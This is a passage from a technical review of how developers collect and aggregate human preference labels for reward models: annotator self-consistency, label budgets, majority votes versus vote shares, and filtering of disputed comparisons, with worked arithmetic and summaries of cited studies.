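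To see how filtering affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with draws from the full pool, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew from the half of annotators with the lowest ratios, and for 11 when they drew from the half with the highest. Any change of annotators will flip some close votes, so these counts should be compared with counts from random halves of the pool, which the researchers do not report. They also didn't train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

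### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue for sorting answers into types because the types need different treatment. Rewriting a question helps when annotators misread a criterion but not when they have no opinion. One objection is that a developer could skip the sorting and use a better statistical model of noise, which would estimate how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree, since momentary variation can be informative. Someone who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and it can be reasonable to train on it. But a developer can't use a noise model to determine from single votes whether the 75% reflects competing considerations or a habit such as clicking on the left.

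Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but errors don't cancel out if wording or layout pushes many people in the same direction. The reactor prompts may be an example, with a 15-point difference between averages from about 90 people. Adding more annotators would only measure that difference more precisely.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, but attention can lapse between one item and the next, so passing a check doesn't rule it out for any particular answer. The researchers also didn't find a simple way to screen for unstable annotators. Age, education, politics and other characteristics explained almost none of the differences in annotators' inconsistency ratios, and annotators didn't divide into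 reliable and unreliable groups.

Developers can estimate how stable the labels are by relabeling only a small subset of the items, so they don't have to double their budget. The test will remain relevant even if checkable rewards replace human judgment in areas such as mathematics, because developers will still use people's judgments about safety and what users want.

### Stable disagreement without differing values

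A high tau shows that people disagree consistently, but the cause may not be their values. Annotators may read "helpful" differently, and Ghafouri and colleagues give possible readings such as informative, emotionally supportive and practical. If a user writes about losing a job, an annotator looking for information may choose the response that explains unemployment benefits, while one looking for emotional support may choose the one that offers sympathy. Each would make the same choice again next month. They may also agree completely about which response is more informative and which is kinder.

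Psychologists who study tests and surveys call this a failure of measurement invariance, which means that the same question measures different things in different people. Repeating the question can't reveal this fault in the form. A clearer question might remove the misunderstanding, but training a separate reward model for each annotator would preserve it. Saravanan and colleagues likewise warn that tau may reflect different readings of the task as well as differing values.

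Fixed shortcuts also raise tau. If one annotator always picks the longer response to save time and another always picks the shorter one, each will agree with themselves perfectly, as will an annotator who always mixes up the two buttons.

The earlier checks for missing context and for taste also work on persistent disagreement. Other causes need different checks:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
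|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the criterion | Ask separately which response is more informative, kinder and more practical | People agree on the separate questions |
| A shortcut based on length | Make both responses about the same length without changing their substance | The person's choices become less predictable |
| Reversed buttons | Include comparisons with an obvious answer | The person gets nearly all of them wrong |
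| Differing values | Use several comparisons that involve the same value | A person takes the same side across different topics |

The developer can also interview a few annotators about what they thought the question meant, or give half the annotators a more precise definition of "better" and collect repeats from both halves. If tau is much lower with the new definition, the old wording probably caused much of the disagreement. A third group should get a paraphrase of the old wording that adds no information, because any change of wording can affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

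A rule that the more cautious response always wins would also lower tau, but only by hiding a difference in values. The test is informative only if the new wording clarifies the question without prescribing an answer.

Suppose two annotators read the instructions the same way and picture the same user. Across questions about diet, climbing and investing, one consistently prefers responses that respect the user's right to take risks, and the other consistently prefers responses that discourage risk-taking. This is good evidence that their values differ. Value pluralism also requires that both views be defensible, and consistency doesn't establish that, since a person can just as consistently prefer responses that demean an ethnic group. The developer has to decide which stable views the AI system should respect, and give reasons for the decision.

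## How many labels to collect, and from whom

Having a comparison judged again, whether by the same annotator or a different one, uses a label that could have gone to a new comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports an annotation cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, and its team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At those rates, 10,000 labels would cost $1,000 to $7,000 and take three to five weeks. The developer has to decide how many comparisons those labels should cover and how many people should judge each one.

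### What a handful of votes can settle

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. If the developer asks one person, the answer will be B 40% of the time. If the developer asks three, B wins when all three choose it or exactly two do:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

Tripling the cost therefore lowers the error rate only from 40% to 35%, and a panel of five lowers it to 32%. ("Error" here means only that the majority label differs from what most people would choose.)

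A small panel also gives a rough estimate of the vote share. If a share p of people prefer A, the share among n labels typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error.

| Labels | Standard error if 60% prefer A | Majority picks B if 60% prefer A | If 75% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 28 points | 35% | 16% | 3% |
| 5 | 22 points | 32% | 10% | 1% |
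| 10 (coin toss if tied) | 15 points | 27% | 5% | under 1% |
| 25 | 10 points | 15% | under 1% | under 1% |

When 90% of people prefer the same response, a single label usually matches the majority, and taking a majority vote over a few more labels removes most of the remaining errors. On a comparison that splits people 60 to 40, a majority vote of 25 people still picks the less popular response 15% of the time. Estimating the 60% share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 92 labels.

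### More comparisons or more opinions

Researchers who have studied this trade-off seem to contradict one another, largely because they were estimating different things.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used human ratings to rank translation systems. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents, with three translators judging each one. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often a second study would agree with the first on the direction of every significant difference the first had found between systems. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

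A system's rank depends on its average score, and single ratings are the most efficient way to estimate an average. If many annotators share the work, B labels spread over comparisons with K labels each give an average whose variance is proportional to

(1 + (K − 1) × alpha) / B

For a fixed number of labels, the variance of a model's estimated win rate is smallest with one label per comparison, as long as alpha is above zero. With an alpha of 0.25 and five labels per comparison, the variance is twice as large, so 10,000 labels on 2,000 comparisons estimate the win rate no more precisely than 5,000 comparisons with one label each.

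Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about test sets. They simulated human ratings based on real datasets, along with two AI models, one slightly worse than the other, and tested how much data it took to tell the models apart. When they measured the absolute gap between a model's average answer and the average human rating, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile, even if it meant having fewer items. With 1,000 items, they still needed at least 25 ratings on each. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

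Absolute error needs many labels per item because, with only one, it can score a worse model as better. Suppose 60% of people prefer A in a comparison, and one model correctly predicts 60% while another predicts 100%. Against a single label, the correct model is off by 0.4 or 0.6, for an average of 0.48. The overconfident model is off by 0 or 1, for an average of 0.40, so it looks better. With 25 labels, the correct model's average error falls to about 0.08, while the other's stays at about 0.40. Squared error ranks the two models correctly even with single labels, averaging 0.24 for the correct model and 0.40 for the overconfident one. So part of the apparent need for 25 or 100 ratings comes from the choice of measure. In the simulation, more human ratings per item also meant more answers from each model, and averaging those answers may account for some of the benefit.

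*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) extended this work to categorical labels. It found that 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough, provided each item had more than ten.

Those simulations treated the ratings on each item as unrelated to those on other items, although one person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. The best number of ratings per item for absolute error then rose from 40 to 100 in DICES, and from 9 to 20 in a dataset of toxic comments. In DICES, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. For accuracy against the most common label, one rating per comment remained best in the toxicity data.

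In the DICES result, the best design for a budget of 1,000 ratings had 100 ratings on each of ten conversations. This worked because Pandita and colleagues made one model worse by corrupting its answers at random, so the fault showed up everywhere. A real model may fail only on certain kinds of prompt, and ten conversations could easily miss them. The toxicity figure is also limited, because each comment had only five real ratings and the simulation had to reuse them to reach 20.

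Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, found it better to spread the budget. They used conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each turn, and predicted the votes on the next turn from some of the votes on the current one. In all 15 tests, predictions were better when votes were spread evenly over all the turns than when some turns had three votes and the rest had none. The difference was significant in 14 tests. A second vote on a turn added between 32% and 38% as much as the first to predictions of another person's vote on that turn. But the budget covered a fixed set of turns, so an even spread could mean two votes on each. They didn't test whether a new item is worth more than a second vote on an old one.

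Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, came closest to testing this for reward models. They trained two language models to read a prompt with two responses and estimate what share of people would prefer the second. They allocated 50,000 labels in two ways and tested the models on 1,000 new comparisons with ten labels each. The figures are the mean squared error of the predicted shares, so lower is better.

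| Training data and method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 comparisons, ten labels each: imitate the vote share | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 50,000 comparisons, one label each: reward based on squared error | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| The same, with a reward based on log-loss | 0.093 | 0.119 |

The broad dataset gave the best result for both models. But with the log-loss reward, it came out barely ahead on Gemma and behind on Qwen, so the training method mattered about as much as the spread of labels. The comparison also doesn't separate these two factors, because the researchers trained on single labels with reinforcement learning and on vote shares with imitation. The labels came from another language model playing randomly chosen personas, whose disagreements may not resemble people's. On 1,000 comparisons judged by human experts,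 the squared-error version agreed with the majority only about one percentage point more often than the better of the ten-label versions.

The evidence for labelling more training items once each is therefore suggestive, but it fits the advice of a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld, which Homan and colleagues cite. That paper recommends this approach when the labels are for training. A sensible starting point is to give most training comparisons one label and collect several labels on a smaller set to check predicted vote shares.

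A developer can also run the experiment on its own data, using *Clean or Annotate* (2021) as a template. The paper compared spending a budget of 12,000 labels on 12,000 examples labelled once with spending it on 4,000 labelled three times. It simulated single labels by drawing one at random from each example's available labels, and a developer could do the same with any comparisons that already have several labels.

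Adding more comparisons helps only if they are good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model, whereas adding curated ones improved it steadily.

### Why stability has to be pooled

Measuring persistent disagreement on a single comparison takes far more data than anyone would collect. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how much would be enough to decide whether tau and the tie share lie above or below chosen cut-offs. If the true values are at least a certain margin from the cut-offs, and δ is the acceptable chance of any mistake, a sufficient number of repeat pairs for each comparison is

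(32 / margin²) × ln(6 × number of comparisons / δ)

For one comparison with a margin of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the guarantee requires 3,200 × ln(120), or about 15,300 pairs of labels. It also requires about 61,000 single votes and 960 votes with a tie option, which brings the total to about 93,000 labels.

The bound is very loose because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the answers lie within a fixed range and so allows for the worst case. The paper's simulations used between 2 and 64 repeat pairs per comparison. An ordinary standard error gives a more realistic figure. If people repeat their first answer 80% of the time, the repeat formula implies that n repeat pairs contribute a standard error of 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n) to the estimate of tau. Keeping the resulting error within 0.1 either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 pairs. That is far fewer than 15,300,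 but it still means asking 250 people to judge the same two responses twice.

The same 250 repeats become useful when the developer spreads them over many comparisons of one type, such as health questions, poems, or requests an AI might refuse. The developer can then estimate the average tau for that type about as precisely as they could have estimated the tau of a single comparison by using all 250 repeats on it. Saravanan and colleagues also envisage collecting repeats on a smaller calibration subset.

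Pooling can hide differences within a type. An average tau of 0.30 could come from a type in which half the comparisons have a tau of 0.60 and the other half have a tau of zero. Splitting the type further would help to show this, but the margin of error grows to about 0.2 with only 60 repeats in a subgroup. The developer should also define the types before looking at the results, because if there are many small groups, a few will look unusually stable by chance.

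### A design for 10,000 labels

One reasonable plan puts most of the budget into breadth and reserves about a third for measuring disagreement:

| Part | Comparisons | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad set | 6,500 | 6,500 (one each) | Cover many prompts for training |
| Overlap set | 500 | 2,500 (five each) | Calculate alpha and test predicted vote shares |
| Repeat set | The same 500 | 1,000 (two of the five people answer again) | Estimate tau |
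| Total | 7,000 | 10,000 | |

With four prompt types, each would get 125 overlap comparisons and 250 repeats. If annotators agree with one another 65% of the time and with themselves 80% of the time, the estimate of tau would have a margin of error of about 0.13 for each type and 0.07 overall. The margins will be wider if a few annotators supply most of the repeats.

The overlap comparisons should be drawn at random within each type, because hand-picked disputes would make alpha too low. If refusals are 5% of the full collection but a quarter of the overlap set, the developer has to weight them down to 5% before reporting a figure for the whole dataset.

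The form should have separate buttons for "about equal" and "cannot judge" throughout. The developer can still estimate tau when there are ties by scoring A as +1, B as −1 and a tie as 0, and multiplying each pair of answers to the same comparison. Tau is then the average product for two answers by the same person minus the average product for answers by two different people. With no ties, this gives the same result as the repeat formula. The software should randomize the order of the responses each time, including for repeats, and record it.

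The split can change once the first results arrive. If nearly everyone agrees about the arithmetic questions, their share of the overlap labels is better used for new comparisons. Deciding how many labels to collect for each item is riskier. Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which turns would benefit most from another vote. Allocating votes by its predictions worked better than spreading them evenly on two datasets but worse on a third, where the available information was a poor guide to which turns needed more votes. Simpler rules, such as giving more votes to the turns with the least certain predictions, were unreliable.

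### Choosing the annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that technical reports often explain such design choices only partly or not at all. The choice of annotators should depend on whose judgment the labels are meant to capture. Trained contractors can apply a developer's written policy, clinicians can check medical advice, and likely users are the best judges of which tone they prefer. Experts and crowdworkers sometimes choose opposite winners, so a vote share that mixes the two groups is hard to interpret without a record of who cast which votes. A developer who wants labels from both groups should have them judge the same overlap comparisons.

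The number of annotators matters separately from the number of labels. Suppose 30% of users consistently want an AI to refuse a certain kind of request. In a random sample of 20 annotators, the share with that view has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, however many comparisons each person judges. With 200 annotators, the standard error is about 3 points. If 5% of users hold another view, a random sample of 20 will include none of them 36% of the time. For the 10,000-label plan, 200 people could give 50 labels each, including five repeats.

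Riley and colleagues recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work, although their own results were mixed. Rankings for translation into German were more stable with equal shares, but those for translation into Chinese were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating. They attribute the Chinese result to excessive noise in how raters judged individual documents. For preference data, capping the number of labels per person is a sensible precaution because it limits how much one annotator's habits can shape the reward model.

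The number of ratings needed also depends on how items are assigned to annotators. In the toxicity dataset, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When Pandita and colleagues allowed for this, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. If one group of annotators rates one batch of poems and another group rates a different batch, differences between the groups look like differences between the poems. Drawing a new set of annotators for each overlap comparison reduces this problem.

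### Identifiers, privacy and public datasets

Each label needs a code that identifies the same annotator throughout the project, along with the time, the order of the responses and the version of the instructions. A column for each vote is not enough, because one column can mix votes from different people. Wen and colleagues first assumed that each of the three columns in IEMOCAP, an emotion dataset, held one person's votes, and reported a benefit from choosing which person to ask. When they checked the original files, they found five different sets of annotators behind those columns and withdrew the claim.

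These codes create a privacy risk. Someone who knows how a colleague voted on a few comparisons might be able to identify that person's code and so see their votes on questions about religion, sex or politics. The developer can replace platform account numbers with random codes, store the key separately, and delete it once no more repeats are due. Age bands are safer than exact ages. Annotators should know before they start whether their individual votes will become public. If they would rather not share them, the developer can still publish the vote counts for each comparison, which are enough to calculate alpha. Researchers who need to know which votes came from the same annotator could get that data under a confidentiality agreement.

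Few public preference datasets have both several labels per item and a way to tell the annotators apart. *Whose Gold?* checked four datasets and found both features in two, MultiPref and MT-Bench. The last three datasets in the table contain judgments of single texts or conversations instead of comparisons, but they are useful for testing methods.

| Dataset | What people judged | People per item | Individual labels |
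|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons | 4 | Yes, with annotators identified |
| MT-Bench | Comparisons, with 3,355 votes in all | Varies | Yes, with annotators identified |
| HelpSteer2 | Scores for single responses | 3 to 5 | Yes, in a later release |
| PRISM | Responses in their own conversations | 1 | Yes, but no two people judge the same item |
| DICES | Safety of 350 conversations | 123 | Yes, with annotators identified |
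| Stanford toxicity data | 107,620 comments | 5 | Yes, with annotators identified |
| D3code | Offensiveness of 4,554 items, across 21 countries | Varies | Yes, with annotators identified |

*Whose Gold?* rules out HelpSteer2 for having only combined scores, which was true of its first release. A developer can practise calculating alpha on MultiPref before paying for any labels, but will probably have to collect repeat labels itself.

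## Training on majority votes, single labels or vote shares

When three annotators prefer A and two prefer B, a developer can train the reward model on the majority label, one of the five labels picked at random, all five labels as separate examples, or the vote share of 0.6 for A. The majority label trains the model as if all five annotators preferred A, while the other three methods preserve the 0.6 share on average.

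### Separate rows, vote shares and single labels

Let q be the probability that the reward model gives to an annotator preferring A. If K people vote and a share s of them choose A, the log-loss summed over their labels is

−K × s × ln q − K × (1 − s) × ln(1 − q) = K × [−s × ln q − (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)]

The expression in square brackets is the log-loss against the vote share, which is lowest when q equals s. Training on separate rows is therefore equivalent to training on the vote share, except that a comparison with five labels gets five times the weight of a comparison with one.

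Comparisons with several labels get more weight when each label is a separate row than when the labels are combined into a vote share. In the 10,000-label plan described earlier, 6,500 comparisons (the broad set) have one label and 500 (the overlap set) have labels from five people. Excluding repeats, the overlap set gets 28% of the total weight with separate rows and 7% with vote shares. If refusals make up 5% of the broad set and a quarter of the overlap set, they get 10.6% of the weight with separate rows and 6.4% with vote shares. Dividing each row's weight by the number of labels on its comparison removes the difference. If someone judged a comparison twice, the developer should average the two answers and count them as one vote.

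A single label drawn at random gives the same expected loss as the true vote share. Suppose a share p of people prefer A and the model predicts A with probability q. The label is A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the average loss is −p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q), which is also the loss against the true share. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of categories.

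Single labels add noise. Each training step pushes the score gap in proportion to the label (1 for A, 0 for B) minus q. The average push is p − q whichever target the developer uses, but with single labels the pushes have a variance of p × (1 − p). This variance is 0.24 when people split 60 to 40, 0.09 when they split 90 to 10, and zero when everyone agrees. Using the vote share of five people divides the variance by five but requires five times as many labels.

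### How majority labels exaggerate preferences

Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons that look alike to the reward model, and in each, 60% of people prefer A. As calculated earlier, a majority of three voters picks B 35.2% of the time, so the other 64.8% of these comparisons are labeled A, and the model learns to predict A with 64.8% probability. With five voters, it learns 68.3%. The table gives the share that the model learns, with the matching score gap in brackets.

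| People who prefer A | One label, or the vote share | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% (0.405) | 64.8% (0.610) | 68.3% (0.766) |
| 75% | 75% (1.099) | 84.4% (1.686) | 89.6% (2.159) |
| 90% | 90% (2.197) | 97.2% (3.547) | 99.1% (4.752) |

Majority voting distorts the strength of preferences more as the number of annotators per comparison grows. There is no distortion with one annotator, but with a very large panel every comparison gets the label that most people favour, so a 51% preference looks the same as a unanimous one.

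The distortion is fairly regular, though. Taking the majority of three votes multiplies every gap in the table by 1.5 to 1.6, and taking the majority of five multiplies it by 1.9 to 2.2. Multiplying all the gaps by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of responses, so a model trained on majority labels can predict the preferred response just as accurately while overstating how many people agree. A developer who has only majority labels but knows how many people voted can divide the scores by roughly the factor for that number of votes. A small set of comparisons with individual labels would show whether the correction works.

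Majority labels can also change which response a reward model prefers if the model can't distinguish between kinds of comparison. Suppose 65% of people prefer the longer response in 70% of comparisons, and only 10% prefer it in the other 30%, which are quick factual questions. The longer response then gets 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 10% = 48.5% of individual labels, so a model that detects length but not question type will slightly favour shorter responses. With majority labels, the longer response wins 51.1% of comparisons when three people vote and 53.8% when five do, so the model favours longer responses. This happens because majority labels omit how lopsided the votes on the factual questions were.

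### When a majority vote helps

The argument so far applies when the developer wants to know how many people prefer each response. If one response gets a sum right and the other gets it wrong, the developer wants the model to favour the correct one, however many annotators chose the other. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time with three votes and 84% with five.

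A reward model trained on vote shares would still score the correct response higher, but by only 0.847, the same gap as for a poem that 70% of people prefer. With majority labels from five annotators, the gap is 1.635. A developer who cares more about arithmetic errors than about taste in poetry has good reason to want the larger gap.

Neither the majority vote nor the vote share is quite the right training target. A 3-to-2 vote is weaker evidence than a 5-to-0 vote. If responses A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and each annotator independently picks the correct one 70% of the time, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount.

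| Votes for A and B | Majority label | Vote share | Chance that A is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.986 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.927 |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.700 |

The values in the last column are a better training target when one answer is correct but nobody can check which. Computing them requires an estimate of the annotators' accuracy, which the developer can get by including some comparisons with known answers.

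The advantage of majority voting depends on annotators making independent mistakes. If a wrong answer is so persuasive that each annotator has only a 40% chance of spotting the problem, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single annotator.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an earlier summarisation project in which taking the most common of three labels raised agreement from 72% to 77%. When the project's researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise probably came from people noticing errors in the summaries, and some from deferring to colleagues. A majority vote can correct some labelling mistakes, but it also discards sincere minority views.

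### Dropping or down-weighting disputed comparisons

Some developers use only the comparisons on which annotators agree. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer A, and the developer keeps a comparison only if all three annotators chose the same response. All three choose A with probability 0.216 and B with probability 0.064, so A wins 77.1% of the comparisons that remain. The odds are 0.6³ to 0.4³, so requiring all three annotators to agree makes the score gap exactly three times as large.

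A milder approach keeps every majority label but weights it by the margin of the vote, so a 3-to-0 vote gets a weight of 1 and a 2-to-1 vote gets a weight of 1/3. The difference between these weights is twice the difference between the majority's vote shares, which are 1 and 2/3.

| Training data, when 60% prefer A | Three annotators | Five annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Every label, or the vote share | 60% (0.405) | 60% (0.405) |
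| Majority labels | 64.8% (0.610) | 68.3% (0.766) |
| Majority labels weighted by margin | 69.2% (0.811) | 74.7% (1.083) |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 77.1% (1.216) | 88.4% (2.027) |

Removing comparisons with close votes, or giving them less weight, makes the model more confident than training on plain majority votes does, because those comparisons were its only evidence that people disagree about cases of this kind. Both methods are meant to stop the model from learning too much from doubtful labels.

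Filtering also changes the mix of tasks in the dataset. With three annotators, a unanimity rule keeps 28% of comparisons that split people 60 to 40 and 73% of those that split them 90 to 10. If half the comparisons are of poems and split people 60 to 40, and the other half are of arithmetic answers and split them 90 to 10, poems fall from 50% to 28% of the dataset after filtering.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) applied the filtering rules described earlier for HelpSteer3 to a new set of preference judgments on the HelpSteer2 responses. They dropped 10% of the comparisons because the annotations were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero, as it does when two annotators slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other. The filtering raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

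In the same paper, Wang and colleagues test weighting by strength of preference instead of agreement. They multiply the loss by 1 if the chosen response was slightly better, 2 if it was better and 3 if it was much better, which has the same effect as repeating the comparison that many times. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.7 with these weights and 91.5 without them on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models pick the better response. They applied the weights to the combined preferences that remained after filtering. Applying the weights to individual labels would change the target substantially. If 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% think B is much better, A gets a weight of 0.6 and B gets 1.2, so the model would favour B two to one. A developer may want that, but the result no longer estimates how many people prefer each response, and it gives more influence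 to people who tend to choose stronger ratings.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, kept every comparison and changed the loss instead. They subtracted a margin from the score gap before computing the loss, so the reward model needed a larger gap to reach the same loss. The margin was 1 if ten votes were unanimous, 0.6 if they split 8 to 2, and 0 if they were even. Three people estimated how ten people would divide on each of 150 test comparisons. For the 106 prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. For the 44 prompts with one correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The test is too small to settle whether the method works. The ten votes also came from repeated answers by a single language model, and they may split on different comparisons than people's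 votes would.

### Evidence for and against filtering

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, make the most developed case for removing close comparisons. They start from the loss that a developer would calculate if the true share p were known, and compare it with the loss from a single label. If the label names the more popular response, the squared difference between the two losses is

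(1 − p)² × (score gap)²

Averaged over real single labels, the difference is exactly zero. On a comparison that splits annotators 60 to 40, 40% of the labels name the less popular response, and their errors run in the opposite direction from those of the other labels. Close comparisons therefore add noise, which more data can reduce, but they don't bias the model. If every label named the popular response, the difference would be zero when everyone agrees and large when p is near one half, which would suggest training on comparisons with a high p.

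The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used it to measure the score gap for every comparison. They then trained new reward models on the comparisons with the largest gaps and used them to train three language models. GPT-4 judged how often each language model's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset:

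| Language model | All the data | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best subsets contained 40% to 60% of the data. Smaller subsets tended to do worse, which the researchers attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference. Some of the gain may come from picking the best of several subset sizes, since even a random subset beat the full data by 4.5 points for Mistral. But the large-gap subsets almost always did better than random ones of the same size, so filtering probably helped on this task.

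It is less clear that filtering helped by removing human disagreement. The researchers had no repeated human votes and filtered comparisons by the gap between a model's scores for the two responses. When GPT-4 judged a sample of the comparisons 12 times each, it agreed with the dataset's label less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest gaps and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. The small-gap group could contain mislabelled comparisons, near-ties, or cases where GPT-4's judgments differ from people's. A comparison that sharply divides people could still have a large gap and remain after filtering. The new reward models got about as many test comparisons right as before. Their average predicted probability for the chosen response rose, but wider score gaps can raise that without making the model better at identifying the preferred response.

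An older experiment suggests that a developer can filter too much. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the summarisation data. One had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a spread of agreement levels matching the original data, and one was a random sample. The reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 test comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. They also checked how well each model's scores matched expert ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none:

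| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Matching spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The poor result for the low-agreement set is expected, because a model that perfectly learned nearly even votes would score the two summaries in every pair about equally. The difference between the other three sets is harder to interpret. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random set was close in nature to the matching spread, yet the two sets' correlations for factual consistency are 0.69 and 0.35. If two similar samples can differ that much, the gap between the high-agreement set and the matching spread may also be due to chance. The experiment gives a reason not to train only on disputed pairs, and a weaker reason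 not to discard them all.

### Majority labels against all labels

In the most direct test on human preference data, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, once on majority labels and once with each annotator's label as a separate training example. They trained both Bradley-Terry models and regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 score that annotators gave each response in HelpSteer2. They then measured how often each model agreed with the individual annotators on 500 comparisons.

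They also tested whether a small score gap could identify the comparisons annotators disagreed on. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen disputed comparison as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model and labels | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
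| Bradley-Terry, majority | 0.663 | 0.683 | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined scores | – | 0.669 | – | 0.488 |
| Regression, all scores | – | 0.675 | – | 0.481 |

The accuracy differences are too small to favour either method. With 500 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of one to two percentage points, and training on majority labels gave higher accuracy for one type of model and lower accuracy for the other. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a majority vote widens the score gaps but changes few winners.

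Keeping all the labels shrank the reward gaps. On MultiPref comparisons where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the average predicted probability for the winner fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Where most annotators had called a tie, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. But the model became less confident everywhere, including where annotators agreed, and its reward gaps still didn't identify the disputed comparisons, as all the AUROC figures are slightly worse than guessing.

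So training on the right target, vote shares, isn't enough by itself. To predict 60% on one comparison and 95% on another, a model has to tell from the text which one will divide people, and these models didn't learn to do that from roughly 10,000 comparisons. At best, training on vote shares corrected their average confidence. The next step is to change what the model predicts, as distributional reward models do.

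### Soft labels in other tasks

Vote shares have done better in tasks with more votes per item and fewer possible answers. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained some small classifiers on majority labels and others on vote shares, with ten runs of each. They measured the difference between the predicted and actual vote shares with KL divergence, which is 0 when the two match.

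| Task | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, all votes | KL, majority | KL, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness of a text | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The falls in KL divergence in the paper's table are 13%, 16% and 32%, or about 20% on average. The paper gives the average as 32%, which is the figure for the photographs alone. Training on the spread of votes was likely to improve this measure, because the training loss and the measure have the same minimum. The more useful finding is that, over ten runs, accuracy rose on one task and did not detectably fall on any. The classifiers were also more uncertain about the items that divided people, although the correlation was modest (0.28 for the sentence task,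 up from 0.13).

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested single labels, on 10,000 photographs with about 50 votes each. They trained some classifiers on the vote shares and others on one vote per photograph, redrawn at random for every pass through the data. The two methods performed almost identically, as expected from their proof, with a log-loss against the human votes of 0.510 for vote shares and 0.505 for single votes. Majority labels gave a worse log-loss of 0.728. Training on vote shares from only five votes per photograph gave 0.586, which was still better than training on the majority of about 50.

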